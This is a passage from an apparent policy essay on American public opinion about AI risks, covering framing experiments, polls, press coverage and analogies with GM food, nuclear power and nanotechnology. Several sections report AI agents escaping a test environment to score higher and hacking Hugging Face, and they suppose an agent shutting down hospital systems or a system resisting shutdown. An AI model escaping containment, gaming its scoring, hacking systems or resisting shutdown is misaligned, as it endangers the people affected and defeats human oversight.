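A May 2024 experiment with more than 3,000 American adults, published in *Science Communication*, tested longer messages. Some participants read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI for jobs, health care, public safety and education. Others read an article of similar length on its dangers in the same areas, and a control group read only a definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the positive article made people's expectations 0.40 points more favourable and the negative one made them 0.80 points less favourable. The negative article also increased support for federal regulation, but the positive one didn't reduce it.

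Bad news about AI was about twice as persuasive as good news. An earlier experiment with single sentences and pictures found a much smaller effect, with 55% supporting AI's development after a negative message and 59% after a positive one. The greater length of the articles probably explains some of the difference. But the negative article combined several kinds of harm, so it is unclear which of them persuaded readers.

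In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms, for example as "thinking", changes how people see it, and found that it made little or no difference. To check that reading could change opinions at all, the researchers gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of published excerpts about catastrophic risks, one of which compares AI's power to that of nuclear weapons.

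After the reading, participants viewed AI's effect on society more negatively (Bayes factor of about 147,000) and had less confidence in safety testing (37). A Bayes factor here is how many times more probable the data are if opinions changed than if they didn't. For beliefs about AI replacing human work, the data were seven times more probable if nothing had changed. The result for loss of human control was inconclusive, although it was a main subject of the reading.

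This looks like evidence that doom stories lower people's general opinion of AI without teaching them the specific fear. But the questions on control and on safety testing were worded differently before and after the reading, which could have hidden one change or exaggerated the other. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is much more reliable. Comparing the Doomsday readers with the four other groups, who answered the same questions, would have helped.

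Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the extinction argument in person at Harvard in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions.

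Of roughly 180 people there, 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Respondents chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one, so the jump overstates the change. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

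Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. The speaker co-authored the study, and people who attend a weekday evening talk on extinction are unusually willing to think about it. Their starting estimates were ten times the 5% median that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people necessarily recoil from the subject. It suggests that arguments about extinction can persuade people who spend an hour on them, whereas Seismic's test measured what appeals within a few seconds.

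### Which dangers Americans believe in

In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, Ipsos asked whether the growth of AI brought a high risk of each of five dangers. ABC News reported the results.

| Danger | See a high risk | Closest frame |
|---|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% | control |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% | class, if people blame the owners |
| People can't make their own decisions without AI | 62% | health (loss of ability) or control |
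| Economic inequality increases | 54% | class |
| Human extinction | 33% | control |

Extinction came last by a wide margin. Still, a third of Americans see a high risk of it, about the same as the share who see a big chance that AI will make everyday tasks easier (34%).

Belief in the class frame was similar across income levels, with majorities at every level seeing a high risk of greater inequality. This suggests that political outlook matters more than a person's own finances.

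The question probably understates how much people worry about extinction. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and hacking a 90% chance would call only hacking a high risk, but might reasonably worry more about extinction. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 American voters and about 120 AI experts to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios separately. Both groups rated existential disasters as much less likely than economic or ethical harms but more damaging if they occurred. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is puzzling, since few harms could be as large as extinction. Perhaps many of them didn't take the scenario literally.

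The ranking also depends on which topics a poll includes. Ipsos didn't ask about children, mental health or the environment, and Seismic had no theme on the environment or privacy. Other pollsters have used different lists. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll from April that asked whether AI helps or hurts various parts of life. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, describes a January 2026 survey in which voters agreed or disagreed with statements about AI.

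| Survey | What it asked | What came top |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic, October 2025 | which message would most make you act | jobs |
| Institute for Family Studies, January 2026 | agree or disagree | AI harms workers and empowers a rich elite |
| Fox News, April 2026 | does AI help or hurt | privacy (63% hurt, 13% help) |
| Ipsos, October 2026 | is there a high risk | hacking |

In an Institute for Family Studies survey of voters, two statements hostile to AI had the highest net agreement. One was that AI works against "the working man" and installs "a rich and powerful elite". By comparison, 32% of voters agreed and 31% disagreed with Marc Andreessen's claim that AI may be the best thing civilisation has ever created.

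Seismic's inequality messages did badly only three months earlier. The two results are compatible, because the Institute's respondents only had to agree with a statement, whereas Seismic's had to prefer an inequality message to one about their children. The subjects also differed, since the Institute's statement was about workers, liberty and America, which a conservative can support while disliking the word "inequality". Republicans in the Ipsos poll were much less worried about inequality than Democrats were. A patriotic, pro-worker version of the class frame may therefore appeal more across party lines than one about the gap between rich and poor.

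The control frame polls very well when it is the only subject. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, with little difference between the parties. However, agree-or-disagree questions tend to inflate agreement, and no one campaigns publicly against off switches. In the same survey, support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording. It was lowest for national security testing, so a security argument doesn't automatically help.

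Pollsters could avoid the problem of lists by letting people choose their own subjects. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded 1,087 adults answering open questions aloud in March and April. Many used AI and saw its potential, but concern was widespread. Repeating that survey would measure salience better than any of the rankings above.

### What the news has covered

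News coverage matters most for salience, because people can hardly prioritize a danger they never hear about. Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues studied five American newspapers from 2008 to 2019 and found more coverage of AI's benefits than of its risks. Extinction was not among the risks mentioned most, which were misuse, ethical problems, job loss, loss of privacy and the technology's own shortcomings.

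Dennis Nguyen and Erik Hekman analysed thousands of stories from 2010 to 2021 in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. Early stories tended to treat AI as a research topic or as science fiction. Later ones dealt more with its actual effects on the economy and politics, and with disinformation, cybercrime, surveillance and bias. These risks belong mostly to the control frame, in the sense of people using AI on others without their consent.

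Studies published after ChatGPT's release disagree about the tone of AI coverage. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins read 671 British headlines from the first five months of 2023 and found that they swung between great promise and impending danger. Another team studied American and international news and found most articles on generative AI neutral or positive, especially in the business pages. Headlines are usually more dramatic than their articles, so both could be right. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) uses a different pair of categories for the American elite press, which makes its findings hard to match to particular kinds of danger.

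These studies end too early to show how the press framed the events of 2026, when AI agents hacked companies and the heads of the largest laboratories asked for a slowdown. A new count would also need to include video and social media, where many younger people get their news.

### Has 2026 changed the result?

Seismic ran its test nine months before OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The incident gave people a real example of AI getting out of control, which the extinction messages had lacked. Nobody seems to have repeated the test since, although it needed only two days and about a thousand respondents.

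The closest thing to a repeat is a set of focus groups reported in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The sessions took place in late July and August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which words gain or lose their support. One story worked with all four groups. It began with current problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, moved on to the Hugging Face incident, and ended with future catastrophe.

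This partly supports Trippenbach and colleagues, because the story starts with everyday harms. It also suggests catastrophe need not be left out. A listener who has just heard about a real escape may find a worse one easier to imagine. Best-worst scoring can't detect this because it compares messages one at a time, and a story depends on the order of its messages. But the dial tests used small groups and had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the response came from the incident and how much from the familiar complaints before it.

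The public's ranking of AI dangers doesn't seem to have changed. Three months after the incident, Ipsos found extinction in last place, well behind jobs. Hacking came first, and the incident may have contributed to that, but there is no earlier figure for the same question. Quinnipiac found widespread concern about human survival in September, but its question didn't make people choose between dangers. On present evidence, the events of 2026 have probably made extinction easier to talk about without making it the public's leading fear.

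### What would favour each frame

These forecasts cover the United States over the next year or two. Nearly all the evidence behind them is American, and people in countries with stronger protection for workers may react differently to job losses.

If nothing dramatic happens, jobs will probably remain the most common worry people want addressed, and harm to children will continue to prompt most new rules. Protecting children has support in both parties, and a school district or a state attorney general can act without Congress.

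The class frame would gain most from a sharp rise in unemployment among young graduates, especially if a large AI company went public at about the same time. Job losses alone may not be enough, since people can fear for their jobs without blaming anyone. The evidence that AI has become part of a wider grievance against elites is also still indirect. News of new billionaires alongside mass layoffs would give people someone to blame. Unemployment is still low, and this shift has not begun.

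A jury verdict against a chatbot company over a child's death, or another case as well documented as Adam Raine's, would strengthen the health frame. A large study showing that chatbots don't raise the suicide rate would probably not weaken it much. After two decades of reassuring evidence about GM food, far more people still thought it unsafe than safe.

The most likely trigger for the nature frame is a dry summer in which a town restricts household water while a data centre keeps running. In one online experiment, negative messages about AI's environmental effects increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies, so the frame can change opinions when people hear it. The frame's effects would probably stay local. If the data centre's main effect were higher electricity bills, residents would be more likely to complain about who pays than about the environment.

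A federal law that cancelled state AI rules without replacing them would favour the version of the control frame that is about consent. Overriding state laws was the least popular idea the AI Policy Institute tested in June. Parents who had just won protections from their own state could point to a concrete loss and name the people who voted for the federal law.

Fear of runaway AI would grow most after an incident with ordinary victims. The agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed companies. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers without anyone telling it to, and patients died, people would have an example of the danger that felt personal, which they now lack. Reporters would also have a familiar story to fit it into, as they did when the Three Mile Island accident happened. If a criminal had ordered the attack, most people would probably conclude that AI is dangerous in the wrong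 hands and ask for limits on who can use it rather than a halt to its development.

Without such an incident, more warnings from AI executives would probably change little. Several executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, but extinction was still last on the Ipsos list in October. The same warning from a president might do more, at least among the president's own supporters.

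## How AI differs from genetically modified food and earlier controversies

Campaigners who want to slow or stop AI need more than public sympathy, since many unpopular technologies survive. GM food is their most encouraging precedent. Large companies had invested heavily in it and most scientists thought it safe, yet nearly all the big supermarket chains in western Europe dropped it within about three years of the first shipments of mixed GM and conventional soya.

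### The argument by analogy

The basic argument is that public opposition stopped GM food in Europe, AI resembles GM food, and so public opposition could stop AI. A researcher who had taken part in AI protests made the most detailed version of this argument in 2023, considering the narrower question of whether protests could lead the United States to pause AI development on its own within about five years. The United States could do this for a while because it controls so much of the supply of advanced chips.

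The GM food controversy suggests that a pause in AI development is possible, but AI protesters lacked the political allies that European campaigners had in the late 1990s, when Green parties were in government in several countries. In 2023 no governing party wanted a pause. The lack of allies is less of an obstacle now that some AI executives want a slowdown and several US states are suing OpenAI, but neither the president nor Congress has taken the protesters' side.

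GM food is a more useful precedent than nuclear power for campaigners on AI risk in one respect, because its opponents won without a disaster. Some events that weren't about GM food helped them, including the BSE crisis and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which scientists in Scotland announced in February 1997. If AI is similar, campaigners needn't wait for a catastrophe, which might come too late to help their cause.

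The European victory over GM crops shows that such a campaign can succeed, but judging how likely success is requires counting the failures too. The campaign against GM crops in the United States is a very relevant failure, because activists there faced the same companies over the same seeds. They helped to keep GM potatoes and wheat off the market, but GM soya, maize and cotton spread to most of the American farmland planted with those crops. Since the hope is for an American pause in AI development, the American campaign is at least as good a precedent as the European one.

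### What the opposition stopped

Opposition kept GM crops out of most European fields and products labelled as GM off most European shelves. Europe still imports GM soya for animal feed, and its diabetics inject insulin made by engineered bacteria. GM crops kept spreading elsewhere, and by Mohorčich's figures the area planted with them worldwide grew from 39.9 million hectares in 1999 to 185.1 million in 2016.

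Europeans who simply didn't want to eat GM food got most of what they wanted, but those who thought the crops endangered the whole planet got very little. People who fear runaway AI are like the second group, because a system that escaped control in one country would not stay there.

Europe's refusal of GM food had some effect abroad. Mohorčich writes that poor countries that exported food to Europe feared losing sales if customers thought their harvests were contaminated. Other governments concluded that something must be wrong with GM food if Europeans wouldn't have it. A very large market can slow a technology beyond its borders, though in this case it did so mostly among people who sold to that market.

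Public opinion also didn't decide the outcome by itself. Supermarkets could replace the ingredients cheaply, a minority of national governments could block approvals, and few European firms or farmers stood to lose. Low opposition didn't always lead farmers to grow GM crops, either. In 1999 only 30% of people in Spain opposed GM food, and Spain now grows most of Europe's GM maize, but opposition was even lower in the Netherlands, at 25%, and Dutch farmers don't grow it. So the first premise is true in a weaker form, which is that opposition helped to keep one technology out of one region under conditions that favoured the opponents.

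### A comparison

The claim that AI resembles GM food is too vague to be true or false. The table compares Europe, where opponents of GM food won, with the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies.

| | GM food in Europe, late 1990s | AI in the United States, 2026 | For a campaign to stop AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people avoid it? | yes, given a label or another shop | with difficulty at work, in school and in public services | more resentment, but weaker boycotts |
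| Does the user see a benefit? | hardly any | yes, often daily and free | harder |
| Are there substitutes? | ordinary soya | human work, usually slower or dearer | harder |
| Where do opponents have leverage? | supermarkets, test fields, national votes on approvals | data-centre sites, schools, workplaces, courts, the companies' own staff | more targets, each with less effect |
| Who sounds the alarm? | campaigners and a few scientists | campaigners, many researchers and the developers themselves | easier |
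| Are states rivals over it? | in trade | in security as well as trade | harder |
| Can the technology act? | it can spread by pollen and seed | it can plan and carry out tasks | easier to alarm people, harder to undo a mistake |

### What people would give up

Shoppers could avoid GM soya without noticing any difference in taste, but people who refuse AI may give up a free tutor or a tool that saves them an hour every working day. Bans on AI in general are therefore likely to be unpopular, even among people who worry about it.

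Users would lose much less from a pause in AI development. A researcher pointed out in 2023 that a halt to training stronger models would leave today's chatbots on people's phones. Most Americans say they would accept slower development in return for safety standards, so many users would probably accept a pause. They would give up future improvements, including any cures a better model might help find, but people tend to miss those less than something they already have.

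The benefit to users also matters less when other people bear the harm. A recruiter who likes her screening software gains from it as a diabetic gains from insulin, but the applicants it rejects, like shoppers sold genetically modified soya, bear the downsides without an obvious benefit. Opposition to AI will probably come largely from people affected by others' use of it, many of whom use chatbots themselves.

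The lack of good substitutes for AI is a bigger problem for campaigners when the customer is a business. A supermarket that dropped GM soya could sell the same biscuits at about the same price, but a law firm that gives up AI while its rivals keep it may lose clients, so it has a reason to wait for a rule that binds everybody. Shoppers' choices were enough to start the European retreat from GM food, but private choices about AI are much less likely to lead to a similar retreat.

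### Where opponents can push

Pressure on a few large buyers worked against GM crops even outside Europe. Chinese farmers began growing GM tobacco in 1992, but it disappeared between 1995 and 1997 after cigarette makers, mainly American, worried that smokers would reject it. AI companies do not depend on a few large buyers, since they sell to millions of individuals and to firms in every industry.

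In 2023, one researcher doubted that boycotts could stop AI companies, partly because the companies weren't relying on quick profits. OpenAI lost about $540 million in 2022 and kept going. The companies now earn billions and some want to sell shares to the public, so their reputation with customers and investors probably matters more than it did then.

GM crops also had to grow in open fields, which activists could find and destroy. Many did this in secret, because they wanted to make trials more expensive. Protecting a single British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Sabotage doesn't explain the whole decline, because companies also had less reason to test crops that the moratorium would stop them from selling.

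Data centres are the nearest equivalent in AI to fields of GM crops, and local opposition has already cancelled or delayed many of them. Blocking a trial of GM wheat kept the wheat out of a town's fields, but people in a town that blocks a data centre will still use the same chatbots, which run on computers elsewhere. Local refusals affect the industry as a whole only if they create a shortage of sites with power, and companies can respond by building abroad.

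National regulators have a similar difficulty. When Italy's privacy regulator had ChatGPT blocked in the spring of 2023, downloads of software that disguises a user's location reportedly rose by 400%. The block could not have kept out determined users, but it did lead OpenAI to change how it handled privacy, and the service returned within about a month.

AI campaigners have sympathisers inside the companies, a source of leverage that GM campaigners lacked. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and within months Google said it would not renew the contract. The win was partial, since in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. The 2026 letter from staff at the leading laboratories had fewer signatures than the Google letter but concerned the companies' central project.

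In 2023, a researcher advised AI protesters to stress injustice and name a culprit, as GM campaigners did when they called Monsanto "Monsatan". The reasoning was that a slogan about a 10% chance of extinction gives people nobody to be angry with. But calling AI companies villains may recruit members of the public while putting off the employees whose protests carry the most weight. GM campaigners didn't face this trade-off because they had hardly any supporters inside Monsanto.

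The researcher's most encouraging comparison was about money, and it is now out of date. Biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, and in 2023 AI lobbying seemed smaller. But the two rival networks funded by AI money spent nearly as much on the 2026 midterms alone. Lobbying and election spending differ, and one of the networks wants stricter rules, but AI is no longer the poorer industry.

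### Who raises the alarm

The public was worried about GM food, but most scientists were not. AgWeb's *Scientists and Consumers Clash over GMO, Climate Change Beliefs* describes two Pew surveys, published in 2015, in which 88% of scientists and 37% of American adults thought GM food was safe to eat. Time adds that 57% of the adults thought it unsafe. In Pew's later survey of 20 places, Australians were the most likely to call GM food safe, and only 31% of them did, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Trust in scientists high globally, Pew survey finds* (2020).

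Experts and the public disagree about AI by similar margins on some questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compares the answers that 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts gave Pew in 2024. The experts had written papers or given talks for AI conferences.

| Belief | Experts | American public | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM food is safe to eat | 88% | 37% | 51 |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 |
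| … on the economy | 69% | 21% | 48 |
| … on medical care | 84% | 44% | 40 |
| … on school education | 61% | 24% | 37 |
| … on personal relationships | 22% | 7% | 15 |
| … on elections | 11% | 9% | 2 |

The gap between experts and the public over AI and jobs is almost the same size as the one over GM food, but it is weaker evidence of who is right. Existing evidence can largely answer whether approved GM food harms people, and the scientists came from every field, so few had a career in GM crops to protect. Answering the AI questions means forecasting 20 years ahead, and the experts work in the industry or in research close to it.

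Expert opinion on the worst dangers of AI is not reassuring. In a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024, between 38% and 51% of AI researchers, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Experts also tend to expect faster progress. Stanford HAI reports that where the public and experts disagreed about when AI would reach a given ability, the public expected it later 71% of the time. Teaching people what AI experts believe would probably make them more hopeful about medicine, but it would also lead them to expect more powerful systems sooner. The deficit model, which was already doubtful for GM food, would be a poor guide to AI.

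In the 2015 report, about two-thirds of Americans thought scientists did not clearly understand the health effects of GM crops. Scientists would have disputed that, but AI developers largely concede the equivalent point. Amodei wrote in 2025 that outsiders are right to be concerned that AI companies don't understand how their own systems work.

If Monsanto's chief executive had said that its soya might one day kill everybody, European supermarkets would have quickly stopped selling it. AI companies have said something similar about their technology for years and kept gaining customers. This is most likely because the warnings are about future systems, so people can believe them and still see no danger in asking today's chatbot for a recipe. Expert warnings therefore make it easier to argue for a limit on the next model, but they don't make the current one less popular.

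### Rivalry between states

A European country that refused GM crops lost at most some cheap animal feed. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003 and largely won in 2006, but European farmers still grew hardly any GM crops afterwards, and Europe could afford to defy the ruling.

Governments see falling behind in AI as far more dangerous than falling behind in GM crops, since AI models can also help find weaknesses in an enemy's computers or speed up weapons research. Trump's main argument against slowing down is that China would gain. Even a president who shared the public's fears might hesitate to stop development alone, which makes an American pause much harder to defend than a Europe-wide halt to GM maize.

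Rivals can still make agreements. Radioactive fallout from nuclear tests turned up in milk and children's teeth, and public alarm about it helped bring about the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. The treaty dealt with the fallout, which the public had objected to most, but the three countries moved their tests underground and kept building bombs. A campaign about chatbots and children could similarly lead to safer products without slowing the race to build stronger models.

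### A technology that can act

Farmers have found GM crops growing where nobody planted them, but the plants don't look for ways to spread. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 did look for a way out, because leaving helped them score higher.

AI is more likely than GM food to produce alarming events. Opponents of GM food relied on an unpublished study of rats and a cattle disease unrelated to genetic modification, while AI can cause incidents itself and leave a record of what the system did. A late decision to stop would also be less useful for AI. Shops can withdraw a food, but nobody can recall a model once its files are public, and a system capable enough to resist being switched off would act before the public had decided.

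Unlike genetically modified food, AI can take part in the debate about its own safety. Millions of people can ask a chatbot whether AI is safe, and the chatbot's maker has some influence over the answer. Chatbots can also be persuasive. Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4, when given a few personal details about its human opponent, was the more persuasive side in nearly two-thirds of the online debates that had a clear winner.

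### The worry has moved

In the 1990s Europeans were far warier of GM food than Americans were, but Americans are now among the most negative about AI in a 25-country Pew study. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that 50% of adults in both the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, the highest share in any country surveyed. Australia (49%), Brazil (48%) and Greece (47%) followed, and South Korea had the lowest share at 16%.

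Past opposition to GM food is little help in predicting which Europeans worry about AI.

| Country | Opposed to GM food, 1999 | More concerned than excited about AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 81% | 47% |
| France | 65% | 35% |
| Sweden | 59% | 31% |
| Britain | 53% | 39% |
| Germany | 51% | 29% |
| Spain | 30% | 39% |
| Netherlands | 25% | 34% |

Greece is at the top of both columns, but the other countries show no clear pattern. The two surveys asked different questions, so only the countries' rankings can be usefully compared. Levels of worry also differ in Australia, which was the most relaxed of Pew's 20 places about GM food but is one of the most worried about AI.

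In 2026, concern about AI in several European countries moved closer to the American level. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that concern rose over the year by nine points in Sweden, eight in Poland, seven in the Netherlands and six in Hungary, while it was fairly stable in the United States. Adding these increases to the 2025 figures puts concern at about 40% in Sweden and about 45% in Poland, compared with 52% in the United States in June. Deep national character is unlikely to explain a gap that can shrink this fast.

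Wealth explains part of the pattern. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) reports that a median of 40% of people in 18 high-income countries are more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 31% in 18 middle-income countries. The gap is wider on employment, where 55% in the high-income countries expect AI to reduce jobs, compared with 36% in the middle-income ones. But excitement is about equally rare in both groups, at 14% and 13%, and many people in the poorer countries say they aren't sure, so part of the difference is that fewer of them have formed a view.

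A Gallup study carried out with Microsoft, which sells AI, had much more positive results. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries. Cave's *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* reports that 72% of people on average felt curious, happy or excited about AI, while 41% felt worried, sad or angry. Gallup counted curiosity as a positive feeling, and it was by far the most common one, at 64%, compared with 39% for happiness and 34% for excitement, according to Punto Informatico's *Gli americani hanno paura dell'AI, ma la usano*. People can be curious about something they fear, so Gallup's result is compatible with Pew's, in which Israel was the only country where more people were excited than concerned.

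Americans were among the most pessimistic about AI in both surveys. In Gallup's, 74% of Americans who had heard of AI were worried, the highest share in any country with data, ahead of the Netherlands (67%), Canada (64%) and Britain (63%). Only 36% of Americans saw AI as mostly helpful, while in China and Vietnam more than 90% expected it to improve daily life. Gallup did not yet have data for Germany or France, so its ranking doesn't show how Americans compare with most of western Europe.

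Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* reports a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. The article suggests that Europeans are calmer because they haven't yet felt the harms. They have seen fewer of the job losses that companies attribute to AI. In the US, 63% would see a data centre next door as bad news, roughly two to three times the share in the European countries. Over 40% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know.

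That explanation is plausible, and trust may be another. Distrust of regulators after BSE helps explain why Europeans rejected GM food, and Americans now distrust their own regulators. Stanford HAI reports that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54%. On Pew's 2025 question, the American figure was higher, at 44%, and Greece had the lowest, at 22%. Greece was also among the most concerned countries, which is consistent with the trust explanation, although a comparison of countries can't show that distrust causes concern.

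The public most hostile to AI is in the United States, where the leading companies are, so it can elect the politicians who regulate them. But those politicians would be limiting one of their own country's largest industries, whereas the European politicians who refused genetically modified food were refusing a mostly foreign product.

### Nuclear power, nanotechnology and gene-edited food

A nuclear accident can change a country's energy policy, but its effect varies by country. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months and the last three in 2023. France kept its reactors, and Britain approved a new plant in 2016. Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had decided once before to give up nuclear power, so the accident helped opponents win an argument they had been making for decades. Austria rejected nuclear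 power without such an accident. In November 1978, months before Three Mile Island, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% not to start up a finished nuclear plant.

For AI, this suggests that a serious incident would have its largest effect in countries where organised opponents already have a specific demand. The comparison with nuclear power is a poor guide to what would happen next, because a government can find and shut every reactor in its territory and buy electricity from elsewhere, but it can't find every copy of a published model. Closing its own laboratories also wouldn't protect it from an accident at a laboratory elsewhere.

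Nanotechnology had nearly everything a controversy seems to need. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described how tiny self-copying machines might run out of control and consume the living world, a scenario that became known as the "grey goo" problem. Michael Crichton used a similar idea in his 2002 bestseller *Prey*. The ETC Group, which had given "Terminator" seeds their name, demanded a moratorium. In 2006 about 100 Germans reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, but investigators found that it contained no nanoparticles, and interest faded.

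The public dispute over nanotechnology never came, even though researchers had shown in advance how the technology might divide people. Nobody built the self-copying machines that people had feared. The products that reached shops were things like sunscreen and stain-resistant trousers, and there was no single company to blame and no obvious loser. A frightening story with well-known supporters is evidently not enough to start a public dispute. AI has already proved more contentious than nanotechnology because it has famous owners, identifiable victims and products that most people have tried.

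Supporters of gene-edited food have tried to distance it from the controversy over genetic modification. They avoid the words "genetically modified" and have secured new legal terms, including "new genomic techniques" in the EU and "precision bred" in England. They have also tried to give shoppers a reason to want it. In 2021 a Japanese company began selling a gene-edited tomato with extra GABA, a substance that may lower blood pressure, after giving seedlings to home gardeners. It labelled the tomatoes voluntarily, much as Calgene had done in 1994.

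The renaming strategy has partly worked, though changing EU law took years and opponents still talk about hidden ingredients and corporate control. AI companies that rename their products to shed a bad reputation can probably expect similar results.

AI developers lack the best argument plant breeders had for the safety of gene editing. Gene editing often makes a smaller change than older genetic engineering did, and it followed two decades in which people ate GM food without detectable harm. Each new generation of AI is more powerful than the last, so one model's good safety record is weaker evidence that the next will be safe.
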